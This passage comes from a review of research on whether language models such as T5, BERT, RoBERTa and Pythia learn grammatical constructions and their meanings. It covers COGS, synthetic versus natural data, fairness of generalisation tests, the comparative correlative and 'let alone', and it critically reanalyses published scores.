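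Kim and colleagues measured the problem with *COGS* (2020), a dataset for translating English sentences into logical formulas. Certain words appear in only one grammatical role in the training data. "Hedgehog", for example, is always part of a subject, as in "The hedgehog ate the cake", but the test includes sentences like "The girl saw the hedgehog", where it is the object. T5, a language model pretrained on about a trillion tokens of web text, had scored 83% on the whole test. Kim and colleagues replaced the restricted words in two ways. In one version they used invented strings such as "bahufowu", after checking that none occurred in T5's pretraining text. In the other they added new items to T5's vocabulary, each with a vector that pretraining had never adjusted. The overall score fell to between 64% and 69% with invented strings, and to between 6% and 32% with new vectors.

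They also tested the same words in new sentences that kept each word in its familiar role. The next table leaves out the test items that involve new structures rather than new roles for words.

| Restricted words | New role | Familiar role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real words | 96% | 97% |
| Invented strings | 74–80% | 70–78% |
| New vectors, random starting values | 37% | 79% |
| New vectors, other starting values | 7% | 38–40% |

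With invented strings, T5 did no worse in the new role than in the familiar one. The drop therefore shows that T5 benefits from already knowing a word, but not that it needed to have read the word in the new role. Part of the difficulty may be copying strings like "rkijtgjqamjtwsmcbi" correctly into the formula. With new vectors, the new role lowered T5's score by more than 30 percentage points on top of the general difficulty, so T5 clearly failed to generalise in that case.

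*The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) extended the experiment and confirmed that replacing the words sharply lowers the scores of pretrained models but not those of models without pretraining. This is expected if prior exposure matters, since every word is equally new to a model without pretraining. Kim and colleagues also report that more pretraining made the problem with new vectors worse, but the pattern is uneven. A small T5 scored 75% without pretraining, 52% after 50 million tokens, 79% after 100 million and 28% after the full trillion. The fully pretrained model was also trained on web text, while the others were trained on Wikipedia.

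Pretraining has benefits beyond exposure to the test words. In *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, Orhan (2021) pretrained models only on non-English text or only on program code. These models still did significantly better on *COGS* and a similar English test than models without pretraining.

Invented words could help with the comparative correlative by removing the effect of whatever BERT has learned about "harder". But what it has learned about "the" and the ending "-er" would still apply, so a probe could keep using the adjacency rule. Labels would also become less certain, because a reader can't tell whether "florper" in "the florper the two daxes gorp" is a comparative like "harder" or a noun like "teacher". If it is a noun, the string has the same structure as "the teacher the two boys like".

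Researchers can establish a new word's category by first teaching the word to the model. *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models* (2024) presents an invented verb in a single sentence with some context, such as "You pilked papa an apple, didn't you?" Training changes only the verb's vector. The test then measures the probability the model assigns to the verb in the other construction, as in "You pilked an apple to papa". Any success must come from what the model had already learned about the two constructions plus one example of the verb. As a compromise, researchers can use real words that a model has rarely seen but whose grammar is still clear. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) makes this possible by generating minimal pairs from BLiMP-style templates while controlling word frequency.

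### Longer sentences and unfamiliar structures

Longer test sentences often differ in structure too. *COGS* reports poor results on sentences with more deeply nested clauses than those in training, and notes that such sentences also tend to be longer. The optional phrases in the comparative correlative grammar also mix length with nesting. "After the night under the bridge" adds only words, while "I said that you believe that this is always true" also adds clauses. Comparing additions of equal length would show whether the extra words or the extra clauses lower a probe's score.

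New templates are a harder test, and several of the studies described earlier used them. MSGS had separate templates for testing, McCoy and colleagues withheld some HANS templates, and Yao and colleagues tested their agreement circuit outside its original template.

Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, investigated what kind of training data helps with a new structure. In one part of *COGS*, prepositional phrases like "on the plate" follow only objects in training ("Noah ate the cake on the plate") but follow subjects in the test ("The pizza in the oven burned"). Small transformers without pretraining get none of these test sentences right. With a slightly different output format, Moisio and colleagues' model got 2.1% right. They then added 60% more training sentences by swapping words in the existing ones, but these extra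 sentences with the same patterns made no real difference, and the score was 1.7%.

Adding a new kind of phrase did help. The researchers took an earlier version of the data that included phrases like "painting the spaceship" in "A man painting the spaceship froze", and varied where these phrases occurred.

| Training data | Correct on prepositional phrases in subjects |
| --- | --- |
| Original | 0% |
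| New phrases in subjects only | 0.2% |
| New phrases in subjects and objects | 32% |

Moisio and colleagues suggest that the model needs evidence that different kinds of noun phrase can occur in the same places. The training data provides this when the new phrases share the object position with prepositional phrases and also occur in subjects. If the model had only needed to learn that subjects can be long, the result in the second row should have been as good as the one in the third. The 32% is an average over runs that varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17.6 points.

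For the comparative correlative, this suggests that even many more sentences about cats and numerals would do little to help a classifier recognise "The more she practiced, the better she became". A few templates whose halves contain pronouns or adjectives, or omit the verb, should help more, although a pretrained model may need them less than these small transformers did.

### French and Italian passives

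Samo and Merlo (2026), in *Comparing Natural and Synthetic Structured Data*, tested the step from generated to natural sentences directly, using puzzles about the passive. Each puzzle has seven sentences in a fixed order and asks for the eighth. The sentences vary in three ways: active or passive, one or two participants, and question or statement. This is an English version:

| | Voice | Participants | Type | Example |
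| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | active | two | question | Does the customer pay the bill? |
| 2 | active | two | statement | The student gets the prize. |
| 3 | active | one | question | Does the teacher explain? |
| 4 | active | one | statement | The car moves. |
| 5 | passive | two | question | Why is the case studied by the lawyer? |
| 6 | passive | two | statement | The key is found by the boy. |
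| 7 | passive | one | question | When was the screen touched? |
| 8 | passive | one | statement | ? |

Of the five candidates for the last place, the correct one is a passive statement that doesn't mention who acted, such as "The plants were watered". The others are a passive with "by the speaker", an active sentence with one participant, an active sentence with two, and a question.

The classifier is a small neural network on top of ELECTRA, a pretrained relative of BERT whose weights stay fixed. Samo and Merlo average ELECTRA's token vectors for each sentence and give the network the seven averages. The network produces a vector, and its answer is the candidate whose average is most similar to that vector.

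The researchers built a synthetic and a natural version of the dataset in each language, each with 2,000 puzzles, and used 80% for training and 20% for testing. For the synthetic version, the language model DeepSeek-V3 wrote simple English sentences in fixed structures and translated them. A native Italian speaker proficient in French checked the translations and corrected 43 of the 4,000 French sentences and 64 of the 4,000 Italian ones. The natural sentences came from treebanks, which are collections of grammatically annotated text. The researchers searched these for the required structures and checked samples of the results by hand.

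The scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of a classifier's choices that are right with the share of the right answers it finds. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing among five candidates gives about 0.2.

| Trained on | Tested on | French | Italian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic | Synthetic | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Synthetic | Natural | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Natural | Natural | 0.62 | 0.77 |

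Networks trained on natural puzzles did about as well on synthetic puzzles as on natural ones, and in French they did better on the synthetic ones. Samo and Merlo conclude that models learn the abstract pattern from natural data but may learn artefacts from synthetic data.

The perfect scores are less impressive than they look because all the puzzles follow one template, so the right answer always has the same structure. The network can solve a puzzle without using the seven sentences, by picking a passive statement without an agent. It may not need even that much grammar, because the 2,000 right answers in each synthetic dataset come from only 500 sentences. If the program drew them at random, about 96% of the test puzzles share their right answer with a training puzzle. No whole puzzle occurs in both sets, but the individual sentences must recur, and the network could have memorised them.

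The drop to 0.29 and 0.28 is good evidence that what the network learned from synthetic sentences was not enough for natural ones, but the reason is less clear. Synthetic answers are typically short, like "The data were analysed". Natural ones include "The castle is then sold several times", and others contain names, dates and places. The extra words affect the average of the token vectors, just as long remarks can weaken the signal in a comparative correlative, so a network could fail on longer sentences even if ELECTRA represents the passive equally well in both sets. The sources differ too, since the natural French puzzles take every question from a collection of questions and every statement from blogs, news, reviews and encyclopaedias. A fairer comparison would add names and dates to the synthetic sentences step by step, or remove them from the natural ones, until the two sets differed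 only in who wrote them.

Samo and Merlo repeated the experiment with a version of ELECTRA that they call multilingual, although Google trained it on English text. The overall pattern was the same. After training on natural French puzzles, the network scored 0.99 on synthetic ones. Since a model trained mostly on English could do this, the synthetic puzzles probably require little knowledge of French grammar. After synthetic training, its most common mistake on natural puzzles was choosing the wrong kind of passive sentence, which suggests that it had at least learned to favor passives. The networks based on French and Italian versions of ELECTRA chose active sentences more often.

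### Natural speech as training data

Natural training data does not guarantee good results on synthetic sentences. Padovani, Yang and colleagues (*CAIT*, 2026) built tools for analysing conversations between children and adults, including a program that sorts utterances into nine types, such as imperatives, wh-questions and fragments, which are constructions in a loose sense. They compared several methods, including a small neural network whose only input is a vector for the whole utterance. They trained this network on 2,141 utterances from recordings of one child and caregiver.

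| Method | 1,000 natural utterances | 800 synthetic utterances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules applied to a grammatical analysis | 92.3% | 92.0% |
| Rules applied to parts of speech | 85.7% | 92.4% |
| Neural network on sentence vectors | 70.2% | 55.8% |

A language model wrote the synthetic utterances, 100 for each of eight types. The part-of-speech rules did better on them than on real speech, presumably because the sentences were tidier and more uniform. The neural network did worse on the same sentences, so the drop cannot be due to more difficult grammar.

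Padovani and colleagues overstate the change when they write that the network collapsed on synthetic data. Guessing among the eight types would score about 12%, and the two test sets contain them in different proportions. Real conversations include many fragments, which the network classified well (87.3%), and fewer complex sentences, which it classified badly (39.3%). If the eight types had been equally common in the natural test set, its accuracy there would have been about 64.5%. The difference in proportions therefore accounts for nearly 6 of the 14 points, leaving a drop of about 9.

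The results from French and Italian passives and from child speech are compatible if performance depends on how well the training data covers the test data. Encyclopaedia and news sentences include short, plain passives along with more complicated ones. One family's conversations may include few sentences like those a language model generates to imitate a child. If so, natural sentences help because they vary, and a sufficiently varied set of templates could have some of the same benefit.

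### Synthetic sentences in pretraining

Researchers can also add generated sentences to a language model's training text. In *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026) did this to find out whether models fail some BLiMP tests because the relevant constructions are rare. They trained GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) on 100 million tokens of web text and picked the nine BLiMP sets on which it scored below 50%. For each set, they trained a new model after replacing 1% of the text with documents written by another language model.

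The prompt for these documents specified a template, a genre and some words to include. Each document was supposed to read naturally and contain at least one sentence that fit the template. The added million tokens included only about 3,000 such sentences. A control model was trained on data that included 1% synthetic text that did not target any construction.

| BLiMP set | Web text only | Untargeted synthetic text | Targeted synthetic text |
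| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Only" and "ever" | 20.9% | 17.0% | 69.4% |
| "There" with words like "each" | 23.4% | 12.6% | 51.8% |
| "Who" or "that" before a distant gap | 23.8% | 24.6% | 41.2% |
| "Ever" in questions | 30.8% | 25.2% | 44.2% |
| "It's herself that ..." | 37.2% | 44.7% | 78.9% |
| Questions about part of a subject clause | 40.4% | 31.3% | 52.2% |
| Echo questions | 45.3% | 44.6% | 63.2% |
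| Questions about part of a coordination | 46.5% | 40.7% | 62.4% |
| "Herself" after a relative clause | 49.0% | 50.4% | 46.0% |

Eight of the nine scores improved, though only four ended up clearly above chance. Renduchintala and Bhatia conclude that the main obstacle was a lack of examples rather than the model's design. The improvements show that a small model can learn these patterns from little data. The documents used many different words, so memorised vocabulary is an unlikely explanation. It is unclear whether the model learned constructions or templates, because the templates in the prompts match the grammatical sentences in BLiMP.

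A model might need to learn very little to do well on the test in the fifth row. BLiMP contrasts sentences like "It's herself that Karen praised" with ungrammatical ones like "It's herself that praised Karen". The prompt specified "It's", a reflexive pronoun, "that" or "who", a subject and then a verb phrase. A model that has only learned to predict a noun after "It's herself that" will choose correctly every time. About 30 examples in the whole training text were enough to raise the score from 37.2% to 72.3%. That would be surprisingly few for learning a general principle about reflexive pronouns, but it is plausible for learning a short sequence.

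Related BLiMP sets are a better test because they involve the same grammar in a different template. In the set with a distant gap, "who" is right and "that" is wrong. Targeted text raised the score on this set by 17.4 points, but the score on a shorter version of the same contrast fell slightly, from 52.2% to 51.9%. In the long version without a gap, "that" is right and "who" is wrong. The score on that version fell from 97.5% to 92.4%, so part of the gain was probably a general shift towards "who". The average score across the two long versions rose less, from 60.7% to 66.8%.

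Some of the gains were not specific to the targeted sentences either. The score for "only" and "ever" more than doubled, to about 45%, when the added documents targeted coordination or sentences with "there". About half of the gain in the first row may therefore not come from the examples of "only". Since Renduchintala and Bhatia give one score per condition, random differences between training runs could also explain this part of the gain. Overall, the results are at least as consistent with the model learning templates as with it learning constructions. Generating documents from one template and testing on another would help distinguish these explanations.

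### Did the training data determine the answer?

A model can fail a hard test because nothing in its training data favoured the expected answer over others. Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) argue in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* that such a test is unfair and that failing it reveals nothing about the model's limits.

They define fairness for tasks in which a learner combines the parts of an expression step by step. Each step is a function that takes some values and returns another. A training set is fair if it shows every function with every input the function can receive. A learner that just records these inputs and outputs in a table can then work out every test item.

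Their small example uses statements of the form "if A then B", which are false only when A is true and B is false. B is a truth value with either "not" or "same" in front of it, where "same" changes nothing. That gives eight statements, and four are enough for training:

| Training statement | B works out as | Whole statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| if true then same(false) | false | false |
| if true then not(false) | true | true |
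| if false then not(true) | false | true |
| if false then same(true) | true | true |

The learner also receives the values in the middle column. "Not" and "same" have each appeared with both truth values, and "if" with all four combinations. The learner can therefore solve "if true then not(true)" without having been given that example, because "not" turns true into false, and "if true then false" is false. Without the second row, the examples would not include "not" applied to false or "if" with two true parts, so either answer to "if true then same(true)" would fit them.

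Models can also fail when the data is fair. Geiger and colleagues then built a fair but difficult inference task with sentences like "every tall kid happily kicks every rock". After 500,000 training pairs, four standard neural networks of the time scored between 47% and 54% on new pairs, compared with 33% for guessing among the three labels. Two networks designed to combine the premise and hypothesis phrase by phrase scored 80% and 90%.

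By this standard, it is unfair to train a probe on the comparative correlative templates and then test it on "The more she practiced, the better she became." No training sentence has a pronoun after the comparative, and the adjacency rule fits every label. Ambiguous training sets like those in MSGS are deliberately unfair in this sense, because they are used to test which of two rules a learner prefers, and both rules must fit the training data. The objection applies when someone concludes from the result that the model *cannot* learn the construction.

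Moisio and colleagues find the definition too strict even for tests of ability. People readily understand sentences whose subjects have a structure they have never encountered, so we can reasonably expect the same from a model. Moisio and colleagues also point out that Geiger and colleagues call their condition sufficient for fairness in one place and a minimal requirement in another. Every test with a new structure would be unfair only if the condition is a requirement.

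Results from these tests support part of each position. *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* (2022) reports near-perfect generalisation on a task that earlier models had failed, after simple changes to the training data such as adding more verbs. The earlier failures were therefore weaker evidence about the models than people had thought. But the added sentences did not contain the held-out combinations, so models can generalise from data that would not meet the strict definition.

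For pretrained models, it is difficult to judge whether the test is fair. Their training data includes all their pretraining text, which certainly contains comparative correlatives with pronouns. The test may therefore be fair, but a model could pass it from memory, which is the problem that Kim and colleagues identified.

### Do people generalise to any filler?

Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg object to templates because real slots restrict their fillers more than word classes do, and this also affects what should count as a failure. In their view, people extend a construction more readily to some words than to others, depending on meaning and on what they have heard before, rather than applying exceptionless rules. English speakers say "She told him the news" but not "She explained him the news", although both verbs describe passing on information. A model that treats words differently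 may therefore be behaving as people do, in which case a test should not count the difference as an error.

The comparative correlative dataset is open to this criticism, as the example "the bigger the eighteen sheep date" shows. The criticism also affects how to interpret the experiments with invented words. Kim and colleagues reason that a truly systematic model would do equally well whatever form the new words took. But if people are not fully systematic either, a difference in performance between familiar and unfamiliar words does not prove that a model lacks the construction. A drop to 7% is still hard to explain this way, because nothing about the new words' meanings or histories made them unsuitable as objects.

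One reply is that odd sentences can be clear, like Ettinger and colleagues' sentence about a turquoise giraffe. The objection is therefore stronger for words that do not fit the construction grammatically, like "flatter" in the training list, than for combinations that are absurd but grammatical.

Researchers could partly test this disagreement by asking people to rate how natural each generated sentence is and comparing the ratings with the classifier's confidence. If both drop for the same fillers, the classifier's uneven confidence resembles human judgement. If the classifier fails on sentences that people find natural, unnatural wording does not explain the failure.

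## Recognising a construction and understanding it

A classifier can find every comparative correlative in a text without understanding what the construction means. "The longer the bake, the browner the colour" and "The longer the bake, the paler the colour" are both positive examples, although they make opposite claims about how baking affects colour. Someone who knew no English could learn to sort such sentences by their form. Testing understanding requires questions whose answers depend on what the sentence means.

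Weissweiler and colleagues included such a test in their 2022 study. Probes had separated the two word orders in BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa from the third layer on, so the researchers wanted to know whether these models could also draw a conclusion from the construction.

### Is Terry faster than John?

Weissweiler and colleagues gave the model two general statements, "The stronger you are, the faster you are" and "The weaker you are, the slower you are", followed by the statement that Terry is stronger than John. They then compared the probabilities of "faster" and "slower" in the gap in "Therefore, Terry will be (blank) than John". The second general statement doesn't affect the answer, but it ensures that both candidates have appeared in the text. The researchers chose the adjectives at random, which makes general knowledge less useful.

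A model might still prefer one adjective for an irrelevant reason, so they wrote three variants.

| Variant | Change | Right answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recency | The two general statements swap places, so the right adjective is now the one nearer the gap. | faster |
| Word choice | "Faster" and "slower" swap places, so stronger people are now slower. | slower |
| Names | John is now the stronger one, and the last sentence asks about John. | faster |

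The decision-flip rate is the percentage of items for which a model gets either the original or a variant right, but not both. A model that understood the statements would always be right, so its rate would be 0%. A model that always chose "faster" over "slower" would get every original right and every word-choice variant wrong, so its rate would be 100%.

Eight models were tested on 144,800 sentences, built from 20 adjectives, their opposites and 33 names. The four DeBERTa models scored between 47% and 51% on the original version. BERT-large scored 37%, and 67% when the correct adjective was the nearer one, so it tended to choose the nearer adjective. Changing the names flipped at most 4.3% of decisions, but changing the adjectives flipped between 73% and 99.7%. The 99.7% was for DeBERTa-base, which chose the same adjective almost every time, regardless of the general statements.

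### What calibration changed

If a model finds "slower" more probable than "faster" in almost any text, that preference could hide some understanding. Calibration divides it out:

calibrated score of *a* = P(*a* | test) / [(P(*a* | C₁) + ... + P(*a* | C₅)) / 5]

Here *a* is an adjective, and C₁ to C₅ are five uninformative texts, from which nobody could work out the answer. Weissweiler and colleagues made these texts by deleting both general statements, asking about two people who had not been mentioned, or replacing "stronger" in the sentence about Terry and John with an unrelated adjective. Suppose a model gives "slower" a probability of 0.03 and "faster" 0.02 in the test. If their average probabilities in the uninformative texts are 0.03 and 0.01, the calibrated scores are 1 and 2, so the calibrated answer is "faster".

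They report that accuracy stayed close to 50% even after calibration and that they found no evidence of understanding. That conclusion fits BERT and DeBERTa better than RoBERTa-large. With the unrelated-adjective method, RoBERTa-large scored 69.5% on the original version, 77.8% on the recency variant and 69.2% on the word-choice variant.

How often a model got both the original and its word-choice variant right can also be calculated from the published figures. If *A* and *B* are the accuracies on the originals and the variants, and *F* is the flip rate, that share is (*A* + *B* − *F*) / 2, because *A* + *B* counts each item with two right answers twice and each flipped item once.

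| Model | Right on both | Wrong on both | Right on one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| BERT-large | 0% | 27% | 73% |
| DeBERTa-base | 0.2% | 0.2% | 99.7% |
| RoBERTa-large | 16% | 5% | 79% |
| RoBERTa-large, calibrated | 41% | 2% | 57% |

When calibrated RoBERTa-large changed its answer between the two versions, it was right both times in about 95% of cases, so it was using the general statements in some way. It may not have used their meaning, because the right adjective is always in the same statement as "stronger", and a model could pick whichever adjective appears with that word. This result is also the best of 24 combinations of model and calibration method, so it may be partly due to luck.

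(The 2023 journal version gives a flip rate of 78.3% for the calibrated model, which is impossible. Each flip requires one wrong answer, and the wrong answers in the two versions add up to only 61.2%. The table above uses the 2022 figures.)

### A shortcut through the order of names

In the journal version, Weissweiler and colleagues also tested OPT, a family of models that predict the next word. They dropped the statement about weaker people and compared two complete conclusions, "Terry will be faster than John" and "John will be faster than Terry". Both contain the same words, so a preference for one adjective can't determine which conclusion a model favours. They excluded items on which a model preferred the same conclusion regardless of who was stronger. On the remaining items, accuracy was high for every size of OPT except one.

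However, the two people always appeared in the same order in the correct conclusion as in the sentence before it. The researchers therefore wrote new items with "Terry is less strong than John", where John comes first in the correct conclusion. The scores roughly inverted, and copying the order of the names explains both results.

The new wording ruined OPT's performance, so they infer that the model had not understood the construction. But a model that understood the comparative correlative and overlooked "less" would make the same mistakes. Deleting the general statement would help separate the two explanations, because a model that copies the order of names would still do so without it.

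Oba and Sugawara included the comparative correlative among the nine constructions in *CxMP*. One item states that the harder you work, the stronger you become, and that one person works harder than another, then asks which of them becomes stronger. For each of the 112 comparative correlatives that annotators checked, the majority answered correctly. GPT-5 interpreted most of the nine constructions correctly. In the Pythia family, scores on the comparative correlative rose substantially only in the larger models, and Llama 3.1 did worse on it after instruction tuning.

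These results suggest that newer models do better, but the items have the same weakness as the first OPT test. In both published forms of the question, the right answer is the person named first, even when the two names are swapped. Many people would also guess, without reading the general statement, that the harder worker becomes stronger. GPT-5's score has a further problem because a version of GPT-5 wrote the sentences, and the researchers kept only pairs that a language model had judged consistent.

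A small change to the Terry and John test would deal with these shortcuts. The table gives the right answer to "Who is faster?" in four cases.

| General statement | Terry is stronger than John | Terry is less strong than John |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The stronger you are, the faster you are. | Terry | John |
| The stronger you are, the slower you are. | John | Terry |

A model scores 50% if it always picks the first name, if it assumes strong people are fast, or if it uses the general statement but ignores "less". In the last case, both errors are in the right-hand column. As in HANS, the pattern of errors would show which rule the model was using.

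### Two meanings for one form

In *Beyond Memorization*, Scivetti, Torgbi and colleagues (2025) tested eight constructions through natural language inference. They took premises from real text and used a template for each construction to write the hypotheses. For example, "He hammered the metal flat" is a resultative, in which the action brings about the state named by the adjective. The resultative template produces the hypothesis "The hammering did not cause the metal to become flat", which contradicts the premise. The dataset, CxNLI, has 435 pairs.

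A second dataset, CxNLI-Distinction, has 99 pairs. It uses constructions that have the same sequence of phrases as five of the eight but a different meaning. "I bought the apples fresh", which linguists call a depictive, has the same form as the hammering sentence, but buying the apples didn't make them fresh.

| | CxNLI | CxNLI-Distinction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.58 |
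| o1 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.74 | 0.52 |

The comparative correlative was one of GPT-4o's two weakest constructions in CxNLI, but with the best prompt the model still labelled at least 88% of the comparative correlative pairs correctly. GPT-4o often seemed to interpret depictives as resultatives. For example, it labelled "I bought the apples fresh" as contradicting the claim that the apples were fresh beforehand.

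In CxNLI-Distinction, both meanings have the same form, so a reader has to tell them apart using the words and some knowledge of the things described, such as hammers and apples. A model that assigns each form its most common meaning is taking a shortcut based on form, whereas the shortcut elsewhere in this field is usually to rely on particular words. Scivetti and colleagues attribute the errors to how established each construction is. Resultatives have a very common version with "make" ("I made my hair smooth") that a model could generalise from, while depictives occur with almost any verb.

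The human scores are less reliable than they look because they measure agreement among the paper's own authors, who revised the CxNLI hypotheses until agreement reached 90%. With 99 pairs, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the gap between GPT-4o and o1 might be due to chance, but the gap between people and models is too large to be. All three models date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026.

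### Can fine-tuning teach the meaning?

Mackintosh, Tayyar Madabushi and Bonial (2025), in *Evaluating CxG Generalisation in LLMs via Construction-Based NLI Fine Tuning*, asked whether models would do better after training on the same eight constructions. They wrote 8 to 12 templates for each construction, filled them with fairly uncommon words, and paired every premise with an entailed, a neutral and a contradictory hypothesis. The dataset, ConTest-NLI, has 32,000 pairs, and no verb in a construction's test set occurs in its training set. They fine-tuned two small models and gave GPT-4o three solved examples in the prompt.

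| | CxNLI, before | CxNLI, after | CxNLI-Distinction, before | CxNLI-Distinction, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 66% | 33% | 39% |
| Mistral 8B | 49% | 63% | 36% | 37% |
| GPT-4o, examples only | 88% | 91% | 64% | 65% |

The gains on CxNLI-Distinction are tiny. A gain of six percentage points is about six pairs, and GPT-4o's starting score of 64% is six points higher than its score on the same dataset in *Beyond Memorization*. Mackintosh and colleagues conclude that the models rely on surface cues and that fine-tuning did not give them a transferable understanding of constructions.

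Their training data is a more likely cause than they allow. One of the researchers checked 100 pairs by hand and found that 99 contained the intended construction and 94 had the right label. But the pairs were repetitive, and many were trivial. Entailed hypotheses were sometimes near copies of the premise, and contradictory ones often just contained a word with the opposite meaning. A model could therefore learn much of the task from word overlap and antonyms, the same kinds of cues that classifiers relied on in MNLI.

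The templates also gave each form only one meaning. If a model's training examples with a verb, an object and an adjective are all resultatives, nothing in them indicates that the same form can be depictive, and the training might even make the model more likely to misread depictives as resultatives. By Geiger and colleagues' standard of fairness, failing CxNLI-Distinction after such training shows little about what the models could learn. Training on both resultatives and depictives and testing with new verbs would be more informative.

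### Lifting rocks and crates

"I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" implies that the huge rock is harder to lift. In *Unpacking Let Alone*, Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) tested models trained on about as many words as a child hears. The models were sensitive to the form of the "let alone" construction, even when the researchers had removed related constructions from the training text, but did not draw the right conclusions from its meaning.

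*Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* criticises the sentences in that test, such as "I couldn't lift the orange crate, let alone the green crate". A crate's colour doesn't obviously affect how hard it is to lift, so a model that has learned what "let alone" means might still be unable to apply it. The 2026 study replaced these sentences with ones based on natural scales, such as tiny to huge, and added "much less", "not to mention" and "never mind". It calls the four expressions "paired-focus constructions" because each puts two phrases side by side for comparison.

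The sentence about the rocks has two possible continuations, "Lifting a tiny rock is easier than lifting a huge one" and the same sentence with "harder". Any decent language model should prefer "easier" without help from "let alone". The researchers therefore repeated each item with "or" in place of the construction, which implies nothing about difficulty. They measured surprisal, −log *p*, which is high for improbable text, and calculated

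gap = surprisal of the "harder" continuation − surprisal of the "easier" continuation

A model passes an item if the gap is larger after "let alone" than after "or". The study tested 36 models, and the next table gives some average scores for the four constructions. (Ettin is a 2025 family of small open models.)

| Model | Parameters | Meaning score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-large | 340 million | 49.5% |
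| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 66.9% |
| Ettin encoder | 400 million | 93.3% |
| Pythia | 410 million | 52.0% |
| Ettin encoder | 1 billion | 71.9% |
| Pythia | 12 billion | 96.5% |
| OLMo 2 | 13 billion | 63.9% |

A model doesn't have to be very large to respond to the meaning of a rare construction. The study puts the threshold at roughly 400 million parameters, but scores above it vary so much that size alone clearly isn't enough. Models trained on about as much text as a child encounters still scored at chance on the better sentences, which supports the earlier finding about them.

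A model might pass these items if "let alone" merely strengthened whatever it had already learned about rocks. To check, the researchers reversed some sentences. For example, "I couldn't lift a huge rock, let alone a tiny one" implies, absurdly, that tiny rocks are harder to lift. Pythia 12B also learned to shift towards the absurd conclusion, though its final score on these items was somewhat lower. Two Ettin models depended more on plausibility, especially early in training.

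### Form before meaning

Small models did much better on form than on meaning. The smallest Ettin decoder, with 68 million parameters, averaged 96.3% on the study's grammar tests for paired-focus constructions but 44.4% on its meaning tests. Pythia 12B mastered the grammar tests much earlier in training than the meaning tests.

Oba and Sugawara report a similar order for two OLMo 2 models. The models got roughly 80% of BLiMP's grammatical phenomena right after about 50 billion tokens and improved little after that, while their scores on *CxMP* kept rising until the end of training. However, simple rules can solve much of BLiMP, so some of the early success may come from shortcuts.

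The models also seem to have used shortcuts before learning the construction's meaning. After "Gianna left Nancy with a receipt", a model might answer "Gianna" both when asked who provided the receipt and when asked who received it. The difference in accuracy between two such questions was small early in training, when the models were mostly guessing. It grew as they adopted such rules, then shrank as they became more accurate.

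Even a large model may depend heavily on familiar words. Oba and Sugawara replaced the content words in four constructions with invented ones and tested Llama 3.1 70B. Its scores fell sharply but stayed slightly above chance. In 2006, Edward Kako found that people can infer some meaning from sentences like "The rom gorped the blickit to the dax." But nobody tested people on the invented-word *CxMP* sentences, so it is unknown how far the model falls short of them.

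According to *Unpacking Let Alone*, human learners don't show the lag between form and meaning. In the experiments in *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026), however, people readily extended a new verb to other sentence forms even when they had not associated any meaning with it. Learning form without meaning is therefore not unique to language models, although the models generalised quite differently from people.

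### Why the studies disagree

The two 2026 studies appear to contradict each other about "let alone". In one, a model with 400 million parameters scores above 90%. In the other, performance on the construction improves substantially only in the larger Pythia models, and open models with 70 billion parameters still fail on some of the nine constructions.

Much of the difference probably comes from the scoring. Suppose the right continuation has 3 bits more surprisal than the wrong one after "or", but only 1 bit more after "let alone". The paired-focus study counts this as a success because the construction narrowed the gap, while Oba and Sugawara count it as a failure because the wrong continuation is still more probable. Their sentences are also more like the one about the crates, in that nothing about Lisa and Emma explains why someone who can't help Lisa would find it even harder to help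 Emma.

A score of 96.5% for shifts does not mean that Pythia 12B would draw the right conclusion 96.5% of the time. A correct preference, in turn, may come from plausibility or the order of names rather than the construction. Reporting both measures for the same sentences would show how often a construction changes a model's answer and how often it only shifts the probabilities.

The earlier conclusion about the comparative correlative now looks too broad. RoBERTa-large scored somewhat above chance on all three tests of meaning: 69% to 78% on the comparative correlative after calibration, 67% on the paired-focus constructions and 67% on *CxMP*. The three scores measure different things, but none of them suggests a complete absence of understanding. Weissweiler and colleagues had proposed that transformers might be unable to learn this kind of meaning. Pythia 12B is also a transformer, and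 its results with "let alone" make that explanation unlikely, at least for constructions like this one.
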